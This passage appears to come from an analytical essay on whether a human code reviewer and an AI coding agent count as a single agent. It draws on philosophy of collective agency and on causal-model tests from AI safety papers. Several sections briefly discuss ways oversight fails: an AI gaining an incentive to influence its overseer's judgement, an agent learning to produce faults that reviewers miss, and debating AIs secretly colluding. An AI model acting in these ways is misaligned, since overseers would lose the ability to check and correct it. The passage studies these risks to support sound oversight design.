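| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority inconsistently holds that there was a contract, that the builder broke it, and that the builder is not liable. If each judge answered each of the first two questions by tossing a coin, this would happen in 6 of the 64 possible patterns of answers, or about 9 per cent of the time. The court can vote on the verdict and accept that its reasons contradict it. Or it can vote on the two questions and let the verdict follow, in which case the court itself holds that the builder is liable, although two of its three judges disagree.

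Pettit calls the general form of this puzzle the discursive dilemma. He argues that any group with declared purposes will run into it and has to apply reason to the group's judgements as a whole, not just to what each member thinks. This suggests a way to tell group agents from groups that only appear to be agents. When a group's earlier judgements commit it to something that most members now reject, the test is whether it keeps to those judgements, openly revises them, or contradicts itself. Pettit (2023) divides group agency into five elements: flexibility in pursuing purposes, members who acquiesce, an authorised voice (which a crowd at a bus stop lacks), the construction of that voice, and a capacity for commitment.

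A pair can be inconsistent over time, even though two parties have no majority that could contradict itself. On Monday the reviewer approves a function that rounds each invoice line before adding. On Thursday the reviewer approves another that adds first and then rounds, and the company's invoices no longer match its accounts. If the pair judges each change without comparing it to earlier ones, it has no standing view about rounding. It begins to form one when the reviewer and the agent both work from a record of past decisions and follow it even when they would both prefer something else.

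Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how group agents form, since deciding to reason as a group looks like something only an existing group agent could do. A reviewer and an AI avoid this puzzle because a company set up their arrangement and wrote the rules. But that makes the company the more plausible group agent. It has purposes, people authorised to speak for it and contracts to honour, and the reviewer and the AI look like two parts of how it makes software.

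### Minds that include notebooks

In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers ask where a person's mind stops. They compare two people who want to visit a museum. Inga remembers the address. Otto has a failing memory, so he writes things down in a notebook he carries everywhere, and he looks the address up there. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she thought about it.

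*The Extended Mind* counts Otto's notebook as part of his mind, though it would not count every notebook. Otto always has it with him, can easily get information from it, trusts that information automatically, and accepted it when he wrote it down. The paper relies on a "parity principle", which holds that something in the environment is cognitive if it works the same way as a comparable process inside the skull. Under this principle, someone who says that Inga has a belief and Otto doesn't must find a difference other than where the information is stored.

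In *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, Aizawa (2012) defends an objection he first developed with Fred Adams. Arguments for extended minds often go from the observation that something influences thinking to the claim that it is part of thinking. A cup of coffee also influences thinking, but nobody concludes that it is part of the mind. Philosophers widely accept that the crude form of this argument is a mistake, but Aizawa says they underestimate how common it still is. Defenders of extended minds would need a rule for distinguishing what is part of thinking from what only influences it.

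Palermos (2013), in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, agrees that the lack of such a rule is the real problem and looks for one in two-way feedback. If a reviewer finds 20 faults and a test program finds 30 different ones, each has a separate share of the 50. But when two systems keep changing each other as they work, each one's contribution depends on what the other has just done, so there may be no separate shares to add up. *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013) supports this with a model of two simulated agents that respond to each other's sounds. When coupled, their neural networks behaved in ways that neither could alone. *Diachronic Constitution* goes further and argues that continuous two-way causation over time is a form of constitution, so the distinction between causation and constitution behind the objection is not always sharp.

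These replies show that a coupled system can do things its parts can't, but not that it has a mind. A traffic jam has no mind, yet its cars respond to each other and the jam can move backwards while every car moves forwards. If two-way feedback were enough, a tax inspector and a taxpayer who had outguessed each other for years would share a mind. It is also unclear how well the replies apply to a reward loop. A reviewer and an agent revising a change together come fairly close to continuous feedback, but retraining happens in separate rounds.

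If the extended mind is a good account of Otto, his notebook is part of his mind, not a second mind, and the belief about where the museum is belongs to him. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who relied on an AI in the right way would have a larger mind that included the AI. The navigation team that Hutchins studied was different, because its thinking belonged to the group, not to any one sailor.

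The trust condition conflicts with oversight. Otto's notebook counts as part of his memory because he relies on it without checking it. A reviewer who accepts the agent's summary of a change in the same way is no longer overseeing the summary. So the better an AI qualifies as part of the reviewer's mind, the weaker the reviewer's approval is as a check on it.

### Going by behaviour alone

Under Daniel Dennett's test for agency, which List also uses, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an agent. Taking that stance means assuming that a thing has beliefs and goals, and predicting what it will do on that basis. This works for dogs and chess programs but not for volcanoes. Unlike all the accounts above, the test doesn't depend on the parties' inner workings, obligations or reasoning.

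Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) apply the same idea to groups in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Several agents form one collective agent if we can predict what the group does by treating their joint actions as rational and goal-directed. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that this is all there is to agency. The next section sets out their formal version.

The main example is the actor-critic, a common type of learning program with two parts. The critic aims only to predict accurately how much reward an action will bring, and the actor aims only to choose actions that the critic rates highly. If the critic has learned that the left lever gives a reward of 3 and the right lever gives 5, the actor pulls the right lever. If the right lever's reward then drops to 1, the critic corrects its prediction and the actor switches to the left. Neither part aims to maximise reward,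 but anyone who assumes that the program as a whole does will predict the switch.

A pair can count as one agent without any shared intention. A reviewer who tries to judge code accurately resembles the critic in actor-critic reinforcement learning, and an agent trained on the reviewer's verdicts resembles the actor. As long as the verdicts follow the quality of the code, the pair may behave as if it pursued sound code. But if the agent's work has come to shape what the reviewer thinks good code looks like, the pair may behave as if it pursued approvals, even though the reviewer might sincerely deny that goal.

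Standards like this are usually criticised for counting too many things as agents. A rock, for example, behaves exactly like an agent that doesn't care what happens. Jørgensen and colleagues deal with this by requiring that a non-trivial agent act differently in at least two situations. A harder problem is that several goals can fit the same behaviour. "Sound code" and "code this reviewer approves" fit the same record until somebody finds a case where the reviewer approves unsound code or rejects sound code.

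Engineers sometimes add a requirement about performance. Rockbach, Fuchs and Bennewitz (2025), in *An Approach to Joint Hybrid Decision Making between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, call a human and an AI a joint agent only if they do better together than either does alone. They measure competence as c = r × P, where P is the chance of reaching the goal and r runs from 1, when no resources are spent, down to 0. In the earlier illustration, the reviewer's approvals raised the share of sound changes from 90 to nearly 98 per cent. If the agent working alone has an r of 0.95 and slow review lowers the pair's r to 0.80, the agent scores about 0.86 and the pair about 0.78. The two would then not be a joint agent, even though their code was better. The pair would outscore the agent alone if quicker review raised their r above about 0.875.

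That result depends on how much weight an observer gives the reviewer's time and which goal the observer chooses. If the goal is the number of approved changes, a reviewer who approves everything instantly makes an excellent partner. Rockbach and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Their measure suits a company deciding whether to pair a person with an AI, but it gives little help in identifying the pair's goal.

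### The code reviewer by all six standards

| Standard | What it requires of the reviewer and the agent | Do they meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared intention | Both intend to produce sound code together, each partly through the other's intention, and each would give up if the other did | Mostly not. The reviewer would carry on with a different agent |
| Joint commitment | Both openly commit themselves, and neither can withdraw alone | No. The company can replace the agent without asking it |
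| We-mode | Both act as members of a group, for the group's reasons | The reviewer may. The agent doesn't have the kind of mind the theory assumes |
| Group agency | The pair has beliefs and goals of its own, keeps them consistent and acts on them | Seldom. The company is a better candidate |
| Extended mind | The AI is always to hand, and the reviewer trusts it without checking | Sometimes, for particular jobs. The AI is then part of the reviewer's thinking |
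| Behaviour | Treating the two as one goal-directed system predicts what they do better than treating them as two | Possibly. Only a test can settle it |

The pair falls short of a shared intention, a joint commitment and the we-mode for different reasons, of which the AI's lack of ability is the least important. Coding agents in late 2026 can write a plan, revise it when the reviewer objects, and work on it for a day or more. This looks much like two people fitting their plans together, and Bratman allows that different psychological mechanisms might play the roles his conditions describe. The pair fails mainly because neither party's persistence normally depends on the other's. If the agent disappeared, the reviewer would still want sound code and would use another agent to get it. If the reviewer lost interest, the agent would normally keep following its instructions until somebody stopped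 it. A company could build an agent that behaved differently, so this verdict could change with the design.

Better design alone wouldn't give a person and an AI agent a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. An agent can easily produce the sentence "You said you would review this today", but it would also need the standing to demand the review, so that the reviewer owed it to the agent and not just to the employer. Few people think they owe a coding agent anything of the kind, though that might change with people's attitudes or the law. Tuomela's standard is the hardest for an AI to meet, because he derives a group's mental states from those of its members, whose capacity for thought he takes to be biological. Someone who rejects that assumption could keep the we-mode and count an AI as a member, but would then have to explain what it takes for an AI to act for a group's reason instead of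 just following an instruction that mentions the group.

### The "symbiotic" unit

In the position paper *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) propose treating the human and the AI as one unit from the start. They argue that developers cannot make AI safe by controlling it from outside, because it already shapes what people attend to and how they reason. In their "symbiotic cognitive unit", the human and the AI limit each other, and each does what the other can't. The human sets goals and makes value judgements, while the AI finds patterns and explores alternatives. On their view, safety depends on designing how the two regulate each other.

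Gutoreva and colleagues raise a serious concern about ordinary supervision. A supervisor needs some way of judging the work, and they argue that an AI that reorganises how the supervisor thinks can damage that ability. In the running example, a reviewer who learned what clean code looks like from the agent's changes would have trouble noticing that the agent's style was bad. They also list dangers in handing over judgement without any structure, including loss of skill and the habit of treating one fluent answer as final.

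Gutoreva and colleagues leave open when a human and an AI become a single unit. They distinguish their idea from both distributed cognition and the extended mind, but they describe the AI sometimes as a component of individual cognition and sometimes as one of two cognitive agents that have to coordinate. Under the first description, an error by the AI is an error in the reviewer's own thinking, whereas under the second it is a colleague's mistake that the reviewer failed to catch. They also set aside whether the AI has goals, so we cannot learn from their account what the unit as a whole pursues.

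One suggested measurement is the mutual information between the human's decisions and the AI's over repeated use, which is how much one set of decisions reveals about the other. Suppose the AI recommends approving half of all changes and rejecting the rest. The mutual information is one bit per change if the reviewer always follows the recommendation, if the AI has learned to predict a stubborn reviewer perfectly, or if both are always right without influencing each other. A high score therefore can't distinguish a reviewer who simply defers to the AI from one who makes the right decisions independently.

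Gutoreva and colleagues' other suggestion, to measure how far people's answers depart from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions, is more promising, particularly if some people answer without seeing the suggestion. They concede that nobody has validated the framework directly and that turning its main ideas into measurable variables "remains an open challenge". Until somebody does, calling a reviewer and an AI symbiotic expresses a concern about them but doesn't establish that they are one agent.

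### Which standard for which purpose

An analyst doesn't have to pick a winner among the six, because they answer different questions.

The behavioural standard is the obvious choice for prediction. Suppose a company wants to know what will happen to its approvals when it starts using the code for payments. It needs to know whether the pair will adjust when losses appear, and whether a model with one goal forecasts that better than a model with two. It doesn't need to know whether the agent can make a commitment. The answer may differ between kinds of change, so the company should ask about formatting, payments and security separately.

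The conditions on Otto's notebook are useful for designing checks, even to someone who agrees with Aizawa that the notebook is no part of Otto's mind. The designer can go through everything the reviewer relies on and ask whether it is always to hand and whether the reviewer accepts it without checking. Where both are true, the reviewer's approval doesn't supply a second opinion. For example, a reviewer may read every line of payment code with suspicion and still take the agent's word for what the tests covered. The review then checks the code but not the tests, so the company should have someone else examine the tests.

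Assigning blame requires a standard that includes obligations and the ability to answer for one's actions. Gilbert's account helps identify who could have demanded what from whom. The company could demand careful review, and the reviewer could demand enough time to do it. Pettit's test helps determine whether the company is an agent that can be held to its own policy or a set of managers who each signed something separately. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Sebastian Köhler disagree about whether the reviewer and the AI should count as collaborators or as a person using an instrument, a dispute covered in a later section.

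People are likely to make mistakes when they reach a verdict for one purpose and use it for another. Suppose a test shows that the reviewer and the agent behave like a single system that pursues approvals. That result would help the company forecast the next hundred approvals, but it wouldn't settle what the reviewer knew or could have prevented. It therefore wouldn't establish that the reviewer shares the blame for everything the system did, as the company might argue, or that nobody was to blame because no separate overseer existed any more, as the reviewer might argue.

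## How to test for a single agent with a causal model

Whether a reviewer and a coding agent behave like one system depends on what they would do if approvals began to have different effects. An analyst can make this question precise with a causal model, which lists the variables in a situation, shows which depend directly on which others, and predicts what happens when somebody changes one from outside. Kenton and colleagues use causal models to find the agents in a system and identify what each pursues, and Jørgensen and colleagues extend the method to groups. Both papers deal with small invented cases and learning programs, so applying their methods to a person who oversees an AI is an inference.

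### Changing a rule and seeing who adapts

Kenton and colleagues start with a mouse on the middle square of three. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left 10 per cent. The mouse's chance of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70, if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left.

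The model's object-level variables record which way the mouse chose on a single occasion, where it ended up, and whether it got the cheese. Its mechanism variables describe the rules behind those events, which are the mouse's policy, how slippery the ice is, and how often the cheese is on the right. Each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism variable.

This allows two experiments. An experimenter could change a single event by picking the mouse up once and putting it on the left square, which gives the mouse no reason to behave differently next time. The experimenter could also change a rule by putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and letting the mouse learn this over many trials. Going left now succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so a mouse that wants the cheese will change its policy, while a clockwork mouse that always turns right will not.

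To build the model, the experimenter takes two mechanisms at a time, holds all the others fixed, varies one of the two, and records whether the other changes. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow between them. The slipperiness of the ice doesn't respond to any other mechanism, but the mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese.

In the running example, the object-level variables are one code change, one verdict and one fault in the product. The mechanisms are the agent's policy, the reviewer's standard, and how faults affect customers. Overwriting a single verdict changes only an object-level variable, whereas starting to use the code for payments changes a mechanism, because faults then affect customers differently. The test is to make this second kind of change and see whose policy adapts.

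### Telling a goal from a means

The mouse adapts to the ice, but it presumably doesn't care which square it stands on. Kenton and colleagues separate goals from means by cutting links in the causal model. Suppose we cut the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, so that it has the same chance of getting the cheese wherever it stands. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means. The cheese has no further effects in the model, so the mouse can't be responding to it for the sake of something else, and the procedure labels the cheese as the goal.

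A second cut tests whether the mouse is deciding by removing the effect of its choices on where it goes. The mouse then has no reason to revise those choices when the cheese moves. If they still change, they aren't changing for the sake of their effects, so the procedure doesn't count them as decisions. Finally, the procedure groups decisions with the goals they serve, and each connected group is one agent.

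An analyst could use the first cut to test whether a coding agent's training pursues sound code or approvals. For a trial period, the reviewer approves or rejects code by tossing a coin, while sound code still matters to customers. If training pursues only approvals, it will stop adapting to what makes code sound, as the mouse stopped adapting to the ice. If it keeps adapting, perhaps because automatic tests also supply reward, approval was not the only goal.

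Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents and goals under five assumptions. Two of these are especially hard to meet in a reward loop. Every agent must always choose the best policy for the rules in force, and the experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way.

### Why a frozen model does not pass

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on whenever the room is cold, and the room gets colder. By this test, the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat a trained policy and its training process the same way.

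A causal model can also show where the adaptation comes from. For example, suppose a program repeatedly picks a lever and receives a payout. Its policy in the second round depends on which lever it picked in the first and what that lever paid. When the analyst merges the rounds into one diagram, this dependence becomes an arrow from the payout rule to the policy. If the program stops learning between rounds, the arrow disappears.

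Much of what the coding agent learns about payouts comes from the reviewer's verdicts. If a company changes what happens to approved code and checks the results the next day, before any retraining, it may therefore see no adaptation. The test has to run long enough for the reviewer to learn about the change and give new verdicts, and for the company to train a successor on them.

### Predicting a person instead of asking

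A company might hope to remove the reviewer from the loop by training the AI against a prediction of the reviewer's verdicts. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) considers a similar remedy for programs that recommend posts to users. It defines an AI as having an instrumental control incentive over something if, under every optimal policy, the AI's influence on that thing affects its expected reward. This is possible only if a path in the causal diagram runs from the AI's decision through that thing to the reward. A program rewarded for clicks can have this incentive over users' opinions, because posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. The paper notes that an AI could have the same incentive over its human overseer's behaviour.

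Their remedy is to reward the program for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. Changing the real user's opinions then earns the program no reward. But Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually train such a model on past clicks. If people had reacted differently to recommended posts, the past clicks would have been different, and so would the model and the program trained against it. The program's policy therefore does respond to how people are influenced, through a path that appears among the mechanisms but not in the ordinary diagram.

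Everitt and colleagues had warned that the model must predict the behaviour of the original user, before earlier posts had any effect, and suggested training it to predict clicks on each post as if it were offered alone. The same precaution would apply to a reward model of the code reviewer. If the company collects the verdicts after the reviewer has spent a year reading the agent's code, the reward model will include any effect the code had on the reviewer's taste. The reward model is fixed during any single training run, so an analyst who looks at only one run would miss this effect.

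### One agent as a simpler model

Jørgensen and colleagues compare two causal models of the same system. The detailed model shows every member of a group, while the simple one replaces the group with a single agent. The comparison needs two translations from the detailed model to the simple one, one for events and one for changes to the rules.

The simple model is a valid abstraction if two routes always lead to the same answer. On one route, the analyst changes a rule in the detailed model, works out what happens, and translates the result. On the other, the analyst translates the change first and works out what happens in the simple model:

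P(translated events in the detailed model, after a change) = P(events in the simple model, after the translated change)

This must hold for every change the translation covers, and also when nobody changes anything. The abstraction is "strong" if every rule change the simple model can describe also corresponds to one that is possible in the detailed model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses a similar definition to examine whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm.

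The last requirement is that the single agent in the simple model responds rationally to some goal. Usually that means it plays a best response, which is a policy with the highest expected value given everything else. If the group also meets this requirement, it is one agent with that goal.

A one-agent model and a two-agent model may both fit a company's records of past approvals perfectly, because those records cover only the case in which nobody changed anything.

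### The overseer as critic

The actor-critic program from the previous section can be worked through with numbers. The formulas below come from Jørgensen and colleagues, but the figures and the software setting are invented.

Suppose the coding agent has to choose between exact arithmetic (action 0) and quick arithmetic (action 1). The result is either slow, accurate code (state 0) or fast code that rounds a little (state 1). The chance of state 1 is 0.2 after action 0 and 0.7 after action 1. The reward is a satisfied customer. While the code only draws sales charts, customers dislike waiting and don't notice the rounding, so the chance of reward is 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. The two actions are therefore worth:

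Exact arithmetic: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

Quick arithmetic: 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66

The reviewer, as critic, gives each action a score that should match its worth to customers, and the AI, as actor, picks quick arithmetic.

Now the company starts using the code for payments. Customers will accept slow calculations but not rounding errors, so the two reward probabilities swap. Exact arithmetic is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and quick arithmetic 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. What happens next depends on whether the overseer or the AI adapts.

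| Who adapts after the swap | Reviewer's score for exact arithmetic | Reviewer's score for quick arithmetic | AI's choice | Chance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.74 | 0.34 | Exact | 0.74 |
| Only the AI | 0.26 | 0.66 | Quick | 0.34 |
| Only the reviewer | 0.74 | 0.34 | Quick | 0.34 |
| Neither | 0.26 | 0.66 | Quick | 0.34 |

If both the actor and the critic adapt, a model with one agent that aims for satisfied customers correctly predicts the switch. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any values of these chances, provided that the critic always predicts correctly and the actor always follows the critic. In the other three cases, the model wrongly predicts a switch.

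If only the AI adapts, it keeps choosing quick arithmetic because the reviewer keeps scoring it higher. The AI is still pursuing a goal, because it would change its choice, at once or after retraining, if a manager told the reviewer to reverse the two scores. So the pair pursues the reviewer's approval, and customers benefit only as far as that approval matches what they need.

The company can distinguish the three failures even though customers can't. It can check the scores to see whether the reviewer has noticed the problem. If the scores haven't changed, the company can change them deliberately and see whether the AI's behaviour changes in response. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition of agency, based on Kenton's, under which a system must be able to represent how its actions lead to outcomes. In this pair the reviewer supplies that representation, so if the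 reviewer doesn't update it, the AI keeps acting on an outdated understanding of what customers want.

A reviewer may also update slowly. Suppose the reviewer's scores have moved a fraction w of the way from their old values to the correct ones. The score is then 0.26 + 0.48w for exact arithmetic and 0.66 − 0.32w for quick arithmetic. These are equal when w is 0.5, so the AI's choice doesn't change until the reviewer is halfway to the correct scores. An analyst who watched only the choice, and stopped before then, would wrongly conclude that the reviewer was not adapting.

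The example also shows that analysing two agents separately can mislead. Under the path test from *Agent Incentives*, neither the critic nor the actor, analysed separately, seems to have an incentive to influence the state of the code. Yet together they choose the action that leads to the more rewarding state, which the one-agent model shows directly. A company could likewise establish that its reviewer only judges and its AI only seeks good scores, and still overlook how the two together affect its customers.

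### Reviewers who score against the past

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) put people in the critic's place. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk quickly to a yellow square without crossing green ones, and told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route, and the researchers compared the feedback that the three groups gave on its first step.

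Participants could give feedback from −50 (a scolding and a mild shock) to 50 (praise and treats). For the same step towards the same goal, the average was 9.8 from people whose dog had previously been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. Individual responses varied widely, but the difference between the first group and the other two was statistically significant.

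MacGlashan and colleagues think this is often a sensible way to teach. They compare it to the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the learner does now. If the coding agent always uses exact arithmetic on the sales charts, quick arithmetic has an advantage of 0.66 − 0.26 = 0.40. Once the agent has learned to always use quick arithmetic, the advantage is 0, so the praise stops.

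*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes COACH, a training method built on this idea, as replacing the critic with the human. COACH's developers used it to train a physical robot in five behaviours. They also show that feedback equal to the advantage still leads the learner to a policy that no small change would improve. So a reviewer and an AI can still pursue the right goal as a pair when the reviewer's scores depend on the AI's past work.

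The ideal critic in the worked example responds only to the rules for states and rewards. The participants also responded to the learner's own policy, which adds an arrow from the AI to the overseer. This kind of feedback measures improvement, not quality. A reviewer who remembers a month of bad code from the AI may praise new code that customers would still reject. If the company then trains a reward model on those scores as if they measured quality, the AI's past work will affect the standard the model learns.

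### Parts that never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove (Proposition 16) that a group is at most a trivial agent if every part that makes up its decision keeps the same policy whatever happens to the other rules. Such a group may fit some empty goal, as a rock does, but it never changes its policy in response to anything.

The simple model must be a strong abstraction of the detailed one, and it must preserve every distinction among the circumstances that the group's decision depends on. The proof compares any two settings of the rules in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting corresponds to a possible intervention in the detailed model. The parts respond identically in both cases, so their translated behaviour is also identical. The single agent in the simple model therefore has the same policy in both settings.

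The condition about preserving distinctions prevents a common statistical mistake. Suppose a reviewer always approves short changes and always rejects long ones. If the share of short changes rises from 40 to 80 per cent, so does the approval rate. A model that records only that a change arrived, not its length, would show the reviewer becoming more lenient, even though the reviewer's policy stayed the same.

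If a coding agent has frozen weights and never responds to new information, and its reviewer follows a fixed checklist, the pair meets the requirement that no part adapts. Any goal their work seems to serve must then come from elsewhere, most likely from the people who trained the agent and wrote the checklist. The result doesn't cover pairs in which one part adapts. In the worked example, the actor adapted to the critic's scores, but the pair still did not pursue the reward.

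Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that proving two AIs cannot form a collective agent could help with debate, a proposed safety method in which two AIs argue against each other to expose errors. Debate stops working if the AIs secretly pursue a common goal, and such a proof would offer some assurance against this. Jørgensen and colleagues call Proposition 16 only a first example of such a theorem.

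### Treating countries as single agents

Real groups will rarely match a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how closely the model fits. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each vote on how much to pollute. A citizen gains from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffers from the world's total, and citizens differ in how much they care about each effect.

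The simple model treats each country as one agent with the same kind of preferences as a citizen. Such a country would choose

q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q

where q is its own pollution and Q is the world's. A is how much it values polluting, B is how quickly the benefit fades, and D is how much it minds the total. It therefore pollutes less as the world's total rises.

The experiment changed the citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate them into changes in the countries' preferences, then tested its predictions on 500 more. The baseline predicted that every country would keep polluting as it had before the change.

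| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country maximises the total | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| The country adopts the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| The country follows one citizen picked at random | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first result mainly checks the method, because under that rule the citizens' preferences add up to preferences of exactly the form the simple model assumes. The median result is more informative, because a good fit was not guaranteed. Under the random dictator, the one-agent model did worse than assuming no change, even with extra help from the researchers. Each dictator chooses rationally, but the country has no stable preferences for the model to learn.

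By analogy, a company that sends each code change to a randomly chosen reviewer may be harder to treat as one agent than a company whose reviewers settle their differences first. Both companies' records could show a steady average approval rate. The simulation was designed for simplicity rather than realism, and it doesn't measure how strong this effect would be among reviewers.

### Two parties that share a goal

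It might seem obvious that two parties with exactly the same goal make one agent. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a situation of this kind, now known as an assistance game. A human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on, so the robot has to learn this from what the human does. (The off-switch game, which a later section covers, also concerns a machine that is unsure what a person wants.)

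When Kenton and colleagues apply their procedure to an assistance game, it assigns all the human's and the robot's decisions to a single agent, which they count as an error. The procedure groups decisions by the goals they serve, so it can't separate two agents that share a goal. Kenton and colleagues suggest that looking at what each agent remembers might help to distinguish them.

Jørgensen and colleagues give a small example of why modelling two agents as one can be an error. Two players each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. But if each player makes the best response to the other, there are two stable outcomes: both choose 0 or both choose 1. The players can get stuck at 0 because a player whose partner chooses 0 does best to choose 0 as well.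 The one-agent model predicts only one of the two outcomes that the detailed model allows, so it isn't a valid abstraction.

The result changes if each player assumes that the other will adapt to their choice. Each then expects a payoff of 2 from choosing 1, so both choose 1 and the one-agent model succeeds. Whether two parties with the same goal form one agent therefore depends on how they make their choices.

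Reviewers and coding agents can get stuck in this way too. Suppose a newer coding convention would be better than the one a company uses, but mixing the two causes faults. The agent follows the old convention because the reviewer rejects anything else, and the reviewer does so because all the agent's code follows the old convention. This can happen even if both want the best code. They can escape if one proposes a switch and the other can be expected to follow.

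Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistance game can be reduced to a problem with a single decision-maker. They imagine a coordinator who sees what both parties can see, but not the human's private preferences. The coordinator gives the human a rule of the form "if you prefer this, do that" and tells the robot how to act. For any pair of human and robot policies, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward.

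One example shows the value of coordination. A person makes two items, either paperclips or staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected this would conclude that the person preferred staples and make 90 of them, for a total of 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that they value the two about equally and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the total is 4.08 higher.

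A reviewer might reject an acceptable code change to discourage a habit. This works only if training uses the rejection as feedback on the habit, not as evidence that the code was broken. Reducing the human and the AI to one decision-maker assumes that they have agreed beforehand on what such signals mean, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a real system would have to handle coordination failures.

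The coordinator's task also grows exponentially with the number of possible preferences. It must choose an action for the human under each one, so with three actions and ten possible preferences there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to consider at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by using the fact that the human already knows the preferences. The method also drops the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. These results show that one planner could do as well as a perfectly coordinated pair, but they leave open whether an actual pair behaves like one planner, which is what the test for a single agent is meant to determine.

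### The answer depends on the variables

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure's answer can depend on which variables the analyst includes. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are either correct or not. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether the readings are correct, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision. If it leaves out the readings, the goal becomes a particular kind of thermometer.

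When a causal model leaves out the real goal but includes something that leads to it, the procedure labels that thing as the goal. An analyst who records only code changes and approvals will conclude that the AI and its reviewer pursue approvals, even if the reviewer rejects every change that would harm customers. To test whether the pair pursues sound code or approval, the analyst has to measure both, and has to measure soundness independently of the reviewer's verdict.

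In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether anything counts as an agent depends on an observer's choices about where its boundary lies, which causes to consider, and what counts as a meaningful goal or as adapting. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick in someone's hand, which can be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.

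Their most damaging point is that trivial goals can fit a system's behaviour. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees fits the goal of keeping the setting at 20 degrees, and a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. Some further principle has to rule such goals out. Jørgensen's condition for non-trivial agents excludes the stuck thermostat, but it doesn't distinguish between goals that predict the same changes.

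Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the same behaviour can fit several goals. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or not to be hungry. Similarly, a reviewer and an agent may be pursuing sound code, sound code by Friday, or code that nobody complains about. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

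*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. It proposes instead that genuine agency requires the highest of three classes of information processing.

The dependence on a frame does little harm in forecasting. Every forecast starts from a choice of variables, and once the company has chosen them, whether the pair switches to exact arithmetic is a matter of fact. The dependence matters more when assigning blame, because a company could pick the frame that suits it, for example by leaving out the managers who set the reviewer's deadlines. The analyst should therefore publish the list of variables with the result and repeat the analysis with other reasonable lists, since a finding that disappears when one variable is added is weak evidence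 about who was in charge.

### Loops that never settle, and people who can't be reset

Both papers model an equilibrium, in which each party's policy suits the others'. A reward loop may not reach one, because the reviewer can learn to spot one kind of hidden fault, the successor can learn to produce another, and the reviewer then has to start again. Jørgensen and colleagues say that their models don't capture such cycles, although they can allow for agents that are only approximately rational. Rajcic and Søgaard add that once each agent's choice depends on what it expects of the other, the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

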